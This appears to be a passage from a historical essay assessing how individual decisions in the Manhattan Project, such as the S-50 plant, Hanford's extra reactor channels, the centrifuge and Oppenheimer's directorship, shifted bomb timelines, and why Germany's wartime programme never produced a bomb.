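Oppenheimer had been thinking the same way until early 1944, when he heard about a larger pilot plant the Navy was building in Philadelphia. On 4 March he asked Conant for the reports on it. He saw that if the columns worked side by side, instead of passing uranium along a chain, they could quickly produce a lot of very slightly enriched uranium to feed into Y-12. Uranium enriched to 1% uranium-235 contains about 1.4 times as much of that isotope as natural uranium. On 28 April he wrote to Groves that this could raise Y-12's production by 30 or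 40%, many months before the gaseous-diffusion plant, K-25, was due to start.

Groves approved a full-size plant, called S-50, on 24 June. His advisers thought it would take six months to build, but he gave the contractor four. To save time, the contractor made 21 copies of the Navy's set of 102 columns. The first set started up in September, but leaks limited October output to less than 5 kilograms of barely enriched material. All the sets were running by March 1945, and in June S-50 produced nearly 5,800 kilograms.

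By then the three enrichment plants were working in series. S-50 raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.71% to 0.89%, K-25 raised it to about 23%, and Y-12 did the final enrichment.

The official historians Hewlett and Anderson give an estimate that S-50 brought forward the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb by about a week. On Wellerstein's figures, a shortfall of about 7% would have caused a week's delay. A week's gain is plausible for a plant that reached full operation only four months before the last of the bomb's uranium left Oak Ridge, and it is much less than Oppenheimer had hoped for.

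Groves later regretted not building S-50 sooner, and said the effect on production in June and July 1945 would have been "appreciable". If S-50 had been running well by the autumn of 1944, Los Alamos might have had its 64 kilograms by about 8 June, five and a half weeks earlier than it did. This is a rough upper limit on the time saved. It assumes that Y-12's shipments would have been a quarter larger throughout, because S-50's product contained a quarter more uranium-235 than natural uranium.

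This is generous, because the actual shipments already included some of S-50's benefit. Groves would also have had to approve the plant by about the end of 1943, and the plant depended on steam from K-25's power station. If everything else had been ready, the uranium bomb could have exploded at the end of June, about two and a half weeks before the plutonium test. A gain of less than three weeks would not have changed the date of the first explosion, but it could have brought forward the bomb's first use in war.

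Oppenheimer deserves credit for the week that S-50 saved, although he was not the first to think of using thermal diffusion as a first stage. Murphree had proposed something similar fifteen months before Oppenheimer's letter to Groves, but nobody acted on it. By 1944, Oppenheimer could take a proposal straight to Groves.

### The spare channels at Hanford

The fuel for Hanford's first reactor, B, sat in horizontal channels through a large block of graphite, with river water flowing past to cool it. The Chicago physicists had designed the reactor with 1,500 channels, but DuPont built it with 2,004.

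The first design for the Hanford reactor was small because uranium was scarce. Weinberg (2004), in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, recalled that when he and Eugene Wigner began work on it in 1942, Compton allowed them only 200 tons of uranium. Much more was available by the time DuPont joined. The original channels formed a rough circle, and DuPont added more channels in the corners.

The reactor began running at low power late on 26 September 1944. The operators raised it to 9 of the 250 megawatts it was designed for, but after about an hour the power started to fall. By the next evening the reactor had shut itself down. It started again the following morning, then shut down again when they raised the power.

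John Wheeler, a physicist working with DuPont, worked out the cause from the timing. He explained on Web of Stories that the pattern suggested one radioactive substance was decaying into another, which was absorbing the neutrons. The lifetimes matched those of iodine-135 and xenon-135. Fission was producing the iodine, which decayed into xenon, and the xenon absorbed so many neutrons that the chain reaction stopped. Once the reactor was off, the xenon decayed and the reaction could start again.

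Nobody had expected an absorber as strong as xenon-135. Wheeler had been worried about fission products for some time. He had calculated that the reactor could tolerate a target area of up to about 150,000 barns for any one of them, according to the DuPont chemist Dale Babcock in the Nuclear Museum's *Dale Babcock’s Interview (1986)*. The largest target area then known was about 50,000 barns, and xenon-135's turned out to be about 3.5 million.

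Adding fuel solved the problem by giving the reactor more neutrons to spare. The project's scientists calculated that, even with xenon present, the reactor could run at 14 megawatts with 1,000 channels loaded, 94 with 1,600 and 216 with all 2,004. DuPont finished filling the channels at the end of December.

Many accounts credit George Graves, the assistant technical director of DuPont's plutonium work, with the extra channels. A colleague wrote a comic poem about his insistence on having "stuff to spare". But in the Nuclear Museum's *George Graves's Interview*, recorded in 1986, Graves said there was "some mythology" in the story. He said that he and his superior, Crawford Greenewalt, had agreed early on to keep a 10% safety margin in the reactor's ability to sustain a chain reaction.

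Other people who worked on the project named other engineers and physicists:

- Bankoff (2004), in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, credited Hood Worthington, DuPont's head of design, and said that Worthington's margin of about a third was normal practice in chemical engineering.
- Babcock said that he and Graves took the proposal to the company's manufacturing director, just before the shield blocks with holes for the fuel were due to leave for Hanford.
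- Weinberg had heard that Fermi was the first to suggest 2,004 channels, but that Graves made the decision.
- A profile of Graves by the Nuclear Museum says that Wheeler urged him to add them.

These accounts can't all be right about who came first, but several of them could be true at once. If so many people wanted a larger reactor, Hanford would probably have had more than 1,500 channels even without Graves. DuPont's habit of building in a margin is more likely to have been decisive, though Gosling notes that some of the scientists had criticised it as excessive caution. Groves's choice of DuPont may therefore have mattered more here than any one engineer.

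A smaller reactor would have delayed the plutonium, but by the calculated powers, even 1,000 channels would have kept the reactor running slowly. This supports Babcock, who said only that without more fuel the reactor could not have produced plutonium at the planned rate. Bankoff thought that if the xenon problem had not been overcome, the reactor would have been inoperable and an American invasion of Japan would probably have been necessary.

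The rough estimates below assume that plutonium output was proportional to power and that all three Hanford reactors had the same number of channels. Los Alamos had received the 6.2 kilograms of plutonium needed for one bomb by about 29 May 1945. The powers for 1,500 and 1,650 channels are interpolated from the project's figures, and the dates are calculated by slowing the delivery schedule that Wellerstein reconstructed.

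| Channels in each reactor | Power with xenon (megawatts) | First 6.2 kg at Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|
| 2,004, as built | 216 | 29 May |
| 1,650, a tenth more than the first design | about 110 | late June |
| 1,500, the first design | about 80 | about 21 July |

With 1,500 channels, the plutonium for the test would have arrived about seven and a half weeks later than it did. If Los Alamos had still taken as long to turn the plutonium into a bomb and test it, the test would have slipped from mid-July to early September. A second plutonium bomb would probably not have been ready until October.

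DuPont might have reduced the delay. In July 1944 the third reactor was less than a quarter complete, so engineers could perhaps have enlarged it once they understood the xenon problem. Rebuilding the first would have been much harder, since workers had spent more than four months assembling its shields and graphite. One to two months seems a reasonable estimate of the delay to the plutonium.

The first explosion would have come only three weeks later than it did, because the uranium bomb, which Bankoff's account leaves out, would still have been ready on 6 August.

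### The abandoned centrifuge

A centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast, which pushes the heavier molecules towards the outside and leaves slightly more uranium-235 near the middle. It was the most obvious way to enrich uranium, but American, British and Soviet teams all ran into practical difficulties and gave it up. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States made it work.

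Scott Kemp, who studied this history in 2012, argues that wartime engineers could have done the same. Ord, who relies on Kemp's work, calls abandoning the centrifuge one of the American programme's few mistakes in choosing among methods. He says the later centrifuges were about 50 times more efficient than the other enrichment methods. The changes that made them practical were fairly small and used engineering techniques that already existed. On this account, the wartime teams settled on a basic design too quickly, then kept adjusting it instead of reconsidering its main parts.

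That is good evidence that the centrifuge was possible, but not that it would have produced a bomb sooner. Efficiency reduces the cost of running a plant, but the date of a bomb depends on how long it takes to invent a working machine and build enough of them. K-25's builders waited months for a usable barrier even with enormous resources. A centrifuge plant would have needed large numbers of precise, fast-spinning machines, and nobody can say when the first reliable one would have been ready if work had continued.

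The centrifuge could have brought the uranium bomb forward only if it had enriched a useful amount of uranium before the summer of 1945. That might have happened if someone had found the right design in 1942 or 1943. If the design had been found in 1944, the Americans would probably have been better off finishing the plants they had already started. The centrifuge would therefore probably have saved between nothing and some months, and the evidence does not support a more precise estimate.

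The centrifuge would have been worth more to a country that could not afford plants like those at Oak Ridge. The United States could pay to build and power inefficient plants on a huge scale.

This loss is also hard to trace to one person. Groves dropped the centrifuge when it fell behind, but another general would probably have done the same. Engineers in several countries had got stuck on it, and the project lacked one willing to start the design again.

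### Why a late uranium bomb would have mattered less

Los Alamos had received about 12.5 kilograms of plutonium by 27 June 1945, enough for two bombs. Half went into the device tested in July and half into the Nagasaki bomb. By 1 August the laboratory had received 18.7 kilograms, just over three bombs' worth. Wellerstein read these amounts off a published graph, so they are approximate, but his total for 29 August is within about 100 grams of the laboratory's own inventory.

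The plutonium bomb would therefore still have been available on 9 August if the uranium bomb had been late. A 10% shortfall would have caused an 11-day delay, which might have moved the uranium bomb from 6 August to 17 August. The first explosion would still have been the test on 16 July, and the first use in war could have slipped by only three days, to the date of the Nagasaki bombing. A much longer uranium delay would not have moved either date any further.

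Having a second route limited the effect of delays, but not of speedups. A decision that made the uranium bomb ready five weeks sooner could have brought its first use forward by the full five weeks, because the government would not have had to wait for plutonium.

The uranium route gave less protection against a plutonium failure if the United States needed several bombs. Wellerstein estimates that the United States would not have had enough uranium for a second Hiroshima-type bomb until mid-September. Hanford was separating enough plutonium for about two bombs in August alone. A decision that slowed Hanford could therefore have had little effect on the first explosion but greatly reduced the number of bombs that followed.

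However, nobody in 1944 could count on the plutonium. Groves approved S-50 on 24 June, a few weeks before Los Alamos gave up on a plutonium gun and had to rely on implosion, which might not have worked. If implosion had failed, S-50 would have brought the first atomic bomb forward by a week.

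## Oppenheimer and the plutonium bomb crisis of 1944

In July 1944, when the plutonium works at Hanford was nearly ready to start, the scientists at Los Alamos gave up on building a plutonium gun bomb. A year later they tested an implosion bomb, which was much harder to make. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director and the person most people associate with the atomic bomb, probably had little effect on the date of the first explosion, because the uranium bomb didn't need implosion. He had more effect on how many bombs could follow.

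### Why Groves chose him

In June 1942 Arthur Compton put Oppenheimer in charge of a small group of theorists working on bomb design. Oppenheimer may not have been his first choice. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The man who was nearly Oppenheimer* says that Compton asked Carl Anderson, a Nobel Prize winner at the California Institute of Technology, to head the project with Oppenheimer as his assistant. According to the Nuclear Museum, Anderson declined because of money, his ailing mother and his lack of administrative experience. The offer was for a project based in Chicago, so it was probably for the job Oppenheimer took that June and not for one at the Los Alamos laboratory, which did not exist yet.

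Oppenheimer had no more administrative experience than Anderson. In his memoirs, excerpted in Isegoria's *He had had almost no administrative experience of any kind* (2025), Groves lists this as one of Oppenheimer's two major disadvantages. The other was that he had no Nobel Prize, while Compton, Ernest Lawrence and Harold Urey, who headed the project's three main laboratories, each had one. Nobody Groves consulted showed much enthusiasm for Oppenheimer.

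Groves was sure that Lawrence could do the job, but he thought electromagnetic enrichment would fail without Lawrence. That method was later used for the final enrichment of the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb, so moving Lawrence to Los Alamos might have lost more time than it saved.

Security officers refused to clear Oppenheimer, whose wife, brother and friends included Communists or former Communists. Groves read the evidence himself and overruled them on 20 July 1943, when Oppenheimer had already been at Los Alamos for four months. In his order he called Oppenheimer "absolutely essential to the project". *The doubts of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Wellerstein, 2015) suggests that these associations may have been part of the appeal, because they gave the Army leverage over a man who was already fairly compliant. Groves described them only as a risk worth taking, but he would have been unlikely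 to admit to wanting leverage.

Either way, the choice was very much Groves's own. Another general, hearing so little enthusiasm, could easily have picked someone else.

### An unsteady start

Oppenheimer did not look like a natural manager in early 1943. John Manley, the physicist helping him plan the laboratory, had spent months asking who would be responsible for what. When Manley walked into his office one day in January, Oppenheimer practically threw an organization chart at him. *Here's your damned organization chart*, a Los Alamos history article, takes its title from this episode.

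Oppenheimer had also accepted that the laboratory would be military. On 30 January two physicists from the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, asked him who would have final authority. *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost* quotes one of them as saying "it took some time to get it out of him". They objected to the plan, and the University of California ended up running Los Alamos as a civilian laboratory under contract to the Army. Bacher's opinion carried weight because he was the only man Oppenheimer had approached who had so far agreed to come.

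Wellerstein adds that Oppenheimer's doubts were at times so serious that he considered resigning, and that friends talked him out of it. He learned the job while doing it, with a lot of help.

### The failure of the plutonium gun

Los Alamos began with plans for two gun-type bombs, one for uranium and a faster one for plutonium. The main worry about the plutonium gun was spontaneous fission, in which some heavy nuclei split without being struck by anything. The neutrons they release could start the chain reaction before the two pieces of plutonium had come together, and the bomb would then blow itself apart with a small fraction of its intended force.

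Emilio Segrè, who had worked with Fermi in Rome, measured the rate of spontaneous fission in cyclotron-made plutonium at Berkeley. His detectors were so sensitive that the lights caused extra counts during the day, which his group first blamed on cellos in the next room, according to *Emilio Segre' Leads the Research on Spontaneous Fission*. By June 1943 the group had found no more than 18 spontaneous fissions per gram per hour, which was low enough for a gun-type bomb.

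But reactors would make the plutonium for the bombs, and several researchers pointed out that some of it would absorb an extra neutron and become plutonium-240, which might split spontaneously much more often. Oppenheimer invited Segrè to continue the work at Los Alamos, where the group set up its instruments in a cabin 14 miles from the main laboratory to escape stray radiation. In the spring of 1944 they measured an alarmingly high rate of spontaneous fission in reactor-made plutonium, and by July they were sure of the result. Bernstein (2007) notes that physicists had expected high rates of spontaneous fission but were surprised by how much plutonium-240 the reactor had produced.

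Removing the plutonium-240 would have required another set of separation plants like those at Oak Ridge. Los Alamos stopped work on the plutonium gun on 17 July. Unless implosion worked, Hanford's plutonium would be useless for the war.

It would have been much worse to discover this when Hanford's first plutonium arrived in February 1945. In Physics Today's *Oppie's Colleagues Affirm His Leadership in Manhattan Project* (2000), Hans Bethe, who ran the laboratory's theoretical division, and Robert Christy, one of its physicists, gave Oppenheimer some credit for the early warning, saying he had set up groups to look for anything that might prevent an explosion. That was good management, but the possibility of plutonium-240 was so widely discussed that most directors would probably have ordered the same measurements.

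### Who had kept implosion going

Richard Tolman, another Caltech professor, had thought of implosion by the time Los Alamos opened, and Robert Serber mentioned it briefly in his introductory lectures there in April 1943. Few people who heard the lectures paid attention to the idea, but Seth Neddermeyer did, and Oppenheimer let him start a small programme.

Neddermeyer's group surrounded iron pipes with explosives, set off the explosives and studied the remains. The pipes closed unevenly. William Parsons, the Navy captain in charge of ordnance, gave the work low priority because the gun design seemed much simpler. Bethe and Christy remembered that a year later the group was still shattering material instead of assembling it.

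The Princeton mathematician John von Neumann changed the laboratory's opinion of implosion in the autumn of 1943. Oppenheimer had invited him as a consultant for his knowledge of explosions and shock waves. According to *Trinity by the Numbers* (2021), von Neumann looked at Neddermeyer's tests and argued that a much more powerful implosion could make a bomb from less fissile material than a gun needed. Bombs might therefore be ready sooner, and the plutonium would not have to be so pure. Seidel writes in *Implosion becomes the key to the 'gadget'* (1993) that his argument galvanised the laboratory, and that Groves chided Parsons for concentrating on the "safer" gun.

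The laboratory was lucky to have started work on implosion before it knew the plutonium gun would fail. Von Neumann had recommended implosion because it was efficient. By July 1944 the laboratory had already built a new explosives site and worked out how to set off all the charges at the same moment. Rudolf Peierls had arrived from Britain in February with a method for calculating how an implosion would behave.

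Without von Neumann, much of the work on implosion might have started later, though probably by three to five months rather than nine. Peierls and his colleague James Tuck, who had worked on focusing explosions in England, knew enough to see its potential when they arrived at Los Alamos. Von Neumann, in turn, might have had no implosion experiments to examine without Neddermeyer's tests on pipes.

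George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist who had run an explosives laboratory during the war, had the job of making implosion work. Parsons and Neddermeyer did not get along, so Kistiakowsky came in as Parsons's deputy and dealt with the scientists himself. He was not optimistic. In the spring of 1944 he wrote a mock forecast for the end of that year: the test fails and "Kistiakowsky goes nuts and is locked up".

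### Reorganising the laboratory

Three days after the plutonium gun was dropped, Oppenheimer told his administrative board to give implosion "all possible priority" without neglecting anything essential to the uranium gun. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021) dates the formal reorganisation to 14 August. Bacher led a new division to design and experiment with the implosion bomb, and Kistiakowsky led another to develop the explosives. Bethe kept the theoretical division, while Parsons concentrated on turning the designs into weapons that an aircraft could drop. The laboratory's staff grew from about 1,100 to more than 2,500 within a year.

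Scientists at Los Alamos still could not produce an implosion even enough to rely on. In September, Christy proposed a simpler core, which would use plutonium less efficiently but was much less sensitive to unevenness. Historians have disagreed about whose idea this was. Lorna Arnold credited Peierls, who led Christy's group, while Wellerstein has credited Edward Teller with the concept and Christy with showing that it would work.

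Chadwick and Chadwick (2021), in *Who Invented the Trinity Nuclear Test's Christy Gadget?*, searched the Los Alamos archives and concluded firmly that the idea was Christy's. Christy's first draft of the patent, from 1945, had only his name on it, and Peierls's was added for the joint application of January 1946. The memorandum that Arnold cited calls the two men joint inventors and does not say that the idea was Peierls's. Von Neumann and Teller had described related but more complicated designs. With so many people close to the idea, someone else would probably have reached it within months if Christy had not, but only ten months remained before the test.

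Peierls may have been harder to replace than Christy. He had taken over the implosion calculations from Teller, who preferred to work on the hydrogen bomb. In a 1949 letter quoted by Chadwick and Chadwick, Bethe called Peierls the most effective group leader in the division and said no American of similar seniority could have taken the job without crippling other work. This suggests that Britain's technical help at Los Alamos was more valuable than Groves thought when he called it "practically nil".

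By March 1945 the laboratory had approved an implosion design and scheduled a test for 4 July. *Final Bomb Design* describes how Oppenheimer appointed what he called the Cowpuncher Committee, whose members included Bacher and Kistiakowsky, to "ride herd" on the work. Chemists and metallurgists still had to learn to shape plutonium, a toxic metal whose structure changes with temperature. The Department of Energy says they perfected their techniques just before plutonium began to arrive in quantity in May.

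Few people were confident enough to use the bomb without testing it. Kenneth Bainbridge, who ran the test, feared that a dud dropped on Japan would give the enemy a large amount of plutonium. The laboratory ordered a 214-ton steel vessel to recover the plutonium if the test failed. Shortly before the test, some of the explosive blocks were found to have air pockets, and Kistiakowsky spent most of a night opening the pockets with a dental drill and filling them with molten explosive. The bomb went off on 16 July, twelve days later than planned and eleven months after the reorganisation.

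### How good a director was he?

The people who worked for Oppenheimer rated him extremely highly. Bethe told Web of Stories that Oppenheimer was a very surprising choice, because he was a purer theorist than most of the candidates, but turned out to be the ideal leader. Teller (1983), in *Seven Hours of Reminiscences*, wrote that he had known many laboratory directors and that nobody's work "begins to compare" with Oppenheimer's. He said Oppenheimer followed every part of the laboratory in detail and knew several hundred of its people well enough to understand what motivated them.

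Teller's praise is especially interesting because he had testified against Oppenheimer at the 1954 hearing that ended Oppenheimer's access to government secrets. Teller may have wanted to make amends by 1983, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate Oppenheimer's importance. Bethe and Christy were friendlier witnesses, and Christy had been Oppenheimer's doctoral student.

In their letter, Bethe and Christy called openness within the laboratory Oppenheimer's greatest contribution, and said that he insisted on it against Groves's wishes. Another director might not have done so. About ten people sat on the governing board that decided the scientific programme, some 60 senior scientists met to report successes and problems, and about 300 could attend a general colloquium. People from one part of the laboratory often solved problems in another.

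The testimony is good evidence that Oppenheimer ran Los Alamos very well, but weaker evidence that nobody else could have, since none of these witnesses saw another director try. He also had strong subordinates who made important decisions without him. Bethe said in 1954 that he, not Oppenheimer, had relieved Teller of his work on the wartime bomb.

Anker thinks Oppenheimer's reputation owes much to official publicity. On the day of the Hiroshima bombing, Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, credited the bomb's development largely to Oppenheimer's "genius" and leadership. The Smyth Report came out a few days later, sold 127,000 copies in its first eight printings, and was for some time the only detailed account. Anker argues that journalists and historians learned from it to tell the story as an achievement of physicists, although engineers and chemists outnumbered the physicists.

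He is right about the effect, but secrecy explains much of it, even if nobody planned to glamorise Oppenheimer. The Smyth Report's chapter on Los Alamos, *The Work on the Atomic Bomb*, states that security prevented discussion of important parts of the work, and the report left out implosion. Readers could learn who directed the laboratory and a good deal of nuclear physics that was already public, but not what Neddermeyer, Kistiakowsky or the plutonium chemists had done. The chapter is also fairly restrained about Oppenheimer, mostly describing how he recruited scientists with the "vigorous support" of Groves and Conant.

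Anker's further claim that Groves did not have much respect for Oppenheimer is hard to reconcile with the clearance order. In that private instruction, written two years before there was any publicity to manage, Groves called Oppenheimer essential.

### One bomb or several

The plutonium bomb might have come one to three months later if Groves had appointed a competent but less gifted director who compartmentalised information, as Groves wanted, or who took longer to move people from the gun design to implosion. A director who had also ignored von Neumann's advice in 1943 could have lost six months or more.

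The uranium bomb would have limited the harm from a slower response to the plutonium crisis. On 7 August 1944 Groves gave George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, a new timetable. According to the Department of Energy, Groves expected implosion bombs in the second quarter of 1945 if experiments went well, but considered a uranium gun bomb by 1 August 1945 much more certain. Los Alamos froze the design of the uranium bomb in February 1945, about five months before it had enough uranium to build one. Even a director who developed the gun design more slowly would therefore have had time to spare.

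The table shows what happens if the plutonium bomb is late and the uranium bomb stays on schedule:

| Delay to the plutonium bomb | First explosion | First bomb used in war | Second bomb available for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 July, test | 6 August | 9 August |
| 2 weeks | 30 July, test | 6 August | 23 August |
| 3 months or more | 6 August, Hiroshima | 6 August | mid-September, uranium |

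The greater loss would have been in the supply of bombs after Hiroshima. Groves scheduled only one or two more uranium bombs by the end of 1945, far fewer bombs than Hanford's plutonium could supply. Carr calls the uranium bomb "little more than a one-off gimmick". Norman Ramsey, a physicist at Los Alamos, warned in a memorandum that uranium bombs would be available so rarely that their military effectiveness "will probably be relatively small".

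Ramsey understated the importance of a weapon that destroyed a city, but he was right about supply. If implosion had come three months late, the United States could not have dropped a second bomb until more than five weeks after Hiroshima, and it would have had to decide what to threaten Japan with in the meantime.

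## Why Germany did not build a bomb

When war began in September 1939, Germany had the world's only military programme of fission research, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Fission Research*. Less than three years later the German Army had handed over the work, and nobody in Germany ever ordered the factories needed to make a bomb. The Americans were already on their way to a bomb, and their choices mostly changed its arrival by some months. In Germany, it is hard to name anyone whose choices after 1940 could have produced one.

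### From the Army to Albert Speer

In April 1939 Abraham Esau, the head of physics at the Reich Research Council, a civilian agency, gathered scientists to explore the uses of fission. At the outbreak of war General Karl Becker moved this "Uranium Club" to the Army Ordnance Office, which developed and bought the Army's weapons. Becker, a trained chemist, led both the Council and the Ordnance Office. But Popp and colleagues point out that he and his head of research put the club under Kurt Diebner, a physicist with the lowest civil service rank open to academics.

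Some of the scientists were keen. At a meeting that September, Walther Bothe stood up and said, "Gentlemen, it must be done," according to Erich Bagge, another of the scientists. Bagge recalled this in August 1945, in a conversation that the British secretly recorded, and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close colleague of Werner Heisenberg's, replied that half the people at the meeting had been against it. GHDI's *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, part of an online collection of German historical documents, includes the exchange.

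German conquests soon added large supplies of uranium and heavy water. Even so, the project still had only a few dozen scientists, who tested ways to enrich uranium and built small experimental reactors. It cost about 10 million marks over the whole war, or $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate.

In December 1941, with the invasion of the Soviet Union in trouble, the Army was ordered to stop any research that would not produce results in time for the war. Army Ordnance decided that uranium research would not, and handed it back to the Research Council. The historian Mark Walker explains that the scientists then had to find new backers or risk being sent to the front. In late February 1942 Heisenberg gave a ten-minute lecture to Nazi officials. *An Explosive of Quite Unimaginable Force* (Noll, 2013) takes its title from his description of what uranium could produce. Heisenberg argued that Germany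 should continue the research because the Americans were probably working on the same thing, but he did not promise a bomb during the war.

That spring he and a colleague in Leipzig built an experimental reactor that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, which suggested that a large enough version might sustain a chain reaction. Fermi's group reached the same point a month or two later with a much larger reactor. Its graphite alone weighed about 32,000 kilograms, while the Leipzig reactor contained 570 kilograms of uranium and 140 kilograms of heavy water. The Leipzig reactor exploded later that year, and the heavy water was lost.

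In June 1942 the scientists told Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, that they would need at least three to five years to build a bomb with the resources at hand, according to the introduction to the transcript. That meant the summer of 1945 at the earliest, by which time Germany had surrendered. Also in June 1942, Bush sent Roosevelt his plan for the American plants.

The introduction overstates the decision when it says that the Germans then scrapped the project. The Atomic Heritage Foundation quotes Heisenberg's recollection that the government continued the reactor work on a modest scale but that "no orders were given to build atomic bombs". He was still building reactors in April 1945. Speer remembered that the physicists themselves "didn't want to put much into it". Both men were recalling the decision after the war, when it suited each to leave the responsibility with the other,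 but they agree on the outcome.

Speer backed the V-2 instead, the long-range rocket that Germany fired at London and Antwerp.

### What a German bomb would have cost

To find out whether Germany could have built a bomb, Popp and colleagues compared the money, people and time that the Manhattan Project actually used with what Germany managed to put into the V-2.

Germany spent about 2 billion marks on the V-2, and the United States spent about 2 billion dollars on the bomb. A dollar was worth 2.5 marks in 1940, so the V-2 cost about $800 million, or 40% as much as the bomb. The German economy was about 44% of the size of the American one, so the two programmes were about equally heavy burdens on their countries.

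Ord says that Germany spent more on the V-2 than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project, and concludes that it had the industrial capacity for a bomb. He gives no source for the comparison, and these figures contradict it. Being an equal burden is also not the same as costing the same amount. At the 1940 exchange rate, which is admittedly a crude guide in wartime, Germany would have paid two and a half times as much for a copy of the Manhattan Project as it paid for the V-2:

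| Programme | Cost in dollars | Cost in marks | Compared with the V-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-2 rocket | $0.8 billion | 2 billion | – |
| Whole Manhattan Project | $2 billion | 5 billion | 2.5 times |
| Oak Ridge, for enriched uranium | $1.2 billion | 3 billion | 1.5 times |
| Hanford, for plutonium | $0.39 billion | 1 billion | half |
| Los Alamos, for bomb design | $0.07 billion | 0.2 billion | a tenth |

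Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb. They overstate the expense by putting Oak Ridge at three times the cost of the V-2, when their own exchange rate gives one and a half times. Their technical argument is stronger. Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth tried for two years to enrich uranium by thermal diffusion, but gave up in the autumn of 1941 because it worked much less well with uranium gas than they had expected. They switched to centrifuges of an American design. After the war the designer, Jesse Beams, found that the Germans had never got as far as the Americans had when the Americans dropped the centrifuge at the end of 1943. A plant the size of Oak Ridge would also have been an easy target for bombers.

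The plutonium route looks affordable by comparison. Hanford and Los Alamos together cost about three-fifths as much as the V-2, although Germany would have had to pay extra to put its reactors and chemical plants underground. The V-2 programme used about 60,000 concentration camp prisoners and forced labourers, a third of whom died. The study takes 60,000 as the largest workforce a bomb project could have had, and assumes that the Nazis would have treated those workers in the same way.

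Germany would have had very little time to build bombs that could affect the war. It would have needed several before the Normandy landings in June 1944, or by the end of that year at the latest. Popp and colleagues allow four years for the work, assuming no major delays, so a huge programme would have had to begin by about June 1940. That was the month when McMillan and Abelson's paper on neptunium pointed German scientists to plutonium, the material the programme was meant to produce.

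They would also have known almost nothing about how plutonium behaved. Before anyone had a working reactor, only a cyclotron could make enough of it to study. In 1939 the United States had nine cyclotrons and Germany had none, apart from a very small accelerator in Bonn. Popp and colleagues call the Army's neglect of cyclotrons one of the great unresolved riddles of the story. Germany did have a possible advantage in implosion, because its Navy had already developed shaped explosive charges for sea mines.

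The study's verdict is that a few plutonium bombs were not totally impossible but very unlikely, even with an aggressive start in mid-1940.

### The reactor that never worked

Newer research on the German reactors makes even that look optimistic. In April 1945, Heisenberg's group lowered 664 cubes of uranium into a tank of heavy water in the village of Haigerloch, but the reaction did not sustain itself. Heisenberg wrote in 1947 that his material had been "just insufficient" and that a little more uranium would probably have been enough. Ord also says that this experiment brought the Germans very close.

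Park, Robertson and colleagues tested that claim in *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg's last reactor experiment* (2026). They measured the density of a surviving cube, traced the purity of the heavy water and graphite through wartime and postwar records, and built a computer model that reproduced the measurements Heisenberg's team took in 1945. The model gives a multiplication factor, the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the previous one. A reactor sustains itself when this factor reaches 1.

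| | Uranium (kg) | Heavy water (kg) | Multiplication factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heisenberg's last reactor | 1,538 | 1,549 | 0.94 |
| All the material the German reactor groups had | 2,572 | 1,890 | 0.96 |
| A working reactor with the best mixture | 3,111 | 3,453 | 1.00 |

Heisenberg needed about twice as much uranium and heavy water. He complained that a rival group had received much of the uranium, but pooling all the supplies would still not have provided enough. Graphite would not have solved the problem either, since researchers found that no reactor could have worked with the graphite that Bothe had rejected.

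Heavy water was probably a tighter limit than uranium. Popp and colleagues cite a figure of about 13,700 kilograms for uranium metal produced in wartime Germany, far more than the reactor groups had in cubes. But the Norwegian plant made only 2,840 kilograms of heavy water during the whole war, less than even the most economical working design required.

Park and colleagues conclude that Germany could not have built a reactor during the war, but they show only that it could not have done so with the materials it had, which were those of a small project. A government that wanted plutonium in 1940 could have built more heavy-water plants. According to Popp and colleagues, Harteck's improved process eventually produced 180 kilograms of heavy water a month, which would have supplied a reactor in about nineteen months.

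But a reactor that merely sustains a chain reaction is of little use for making bombs. The first American heavy-water reactor ran at 0.3 megawatts and would have needed more than seventy years to make the 6 kilograms of plutonium for one bomb. A 100-megawatt reactor would have needed 80 days. Germany would have had to go from a failed experiment to a reactor of that size, then separate the plutonium and design the weapon.

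### Did the scientists try?

Popp and colleagues argue that Germany never started a bomb programme, rather than starting one that failed. Before a government could commit the money a bomb required, it needed a reasoned estimate of how the bomb would work, how much material it would take and what its effects would be. Frisch and Peierls gave the British such an estimate in early 1940. In Germany, no scientist volunteered one and no official asked for one.

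Their best evidence is the report Army Ordnance prepared for a conference in February 1942. Its introduction and conclusion praise the new element as an explosive, but its long technical section, based on 140 secret papers, describes no work on it. That section discusses splitting uranium-235 with slow neutrons and uranium-238 with fast ones, but not splitting uranium-235 with fast neutrons, which a uranium bomb depends on. Heisenberg had written about half a page on explosives in a 42-page paper on reactors, and he described something closer to a reactor running out of control than to a bomb.

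Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), judges the scientists' efforts more favourably, though not their later excuses. As Popp and colleagues quote him, whether the Germans tried to build a bomb "depends on the meaning of 'try'". In his view, the Nazi state did not try, because it never made the industrial effort, but the scientists did, in the sense that they worked as hard as they could with the materials and money available. His article *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* (1990) calls the project a nuclear weapons programme whose scientists knew what they were doing. He considers the German and American projects comparable until the summer of 1942.

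Cameron Reed disagrees in his review *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2025), writing that there was "no equivalence" between the two countries' understanding of bombs by then. The British and American reports of 1940 and 1941 had already covered critical mass, explosive force, triggering and practical engineering. Reed is hardly neutral, since he is one of Popp's co-authors, but he is right about what the reports covered.

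The two sides agree that Germany never attempted the industrial work needed to build a bomb. Walker has a good case about the scientists' own efforts on reactors, which they kept building through bombing raids and evacuation until the last weeks of the war. Popp and colleagues have the better case about the scientists' efforts on bombs. A calculation like Frisch and Peierls's needed no factory or budget, so lack of resources cannot explain why nobody in Germany did such a calculation.

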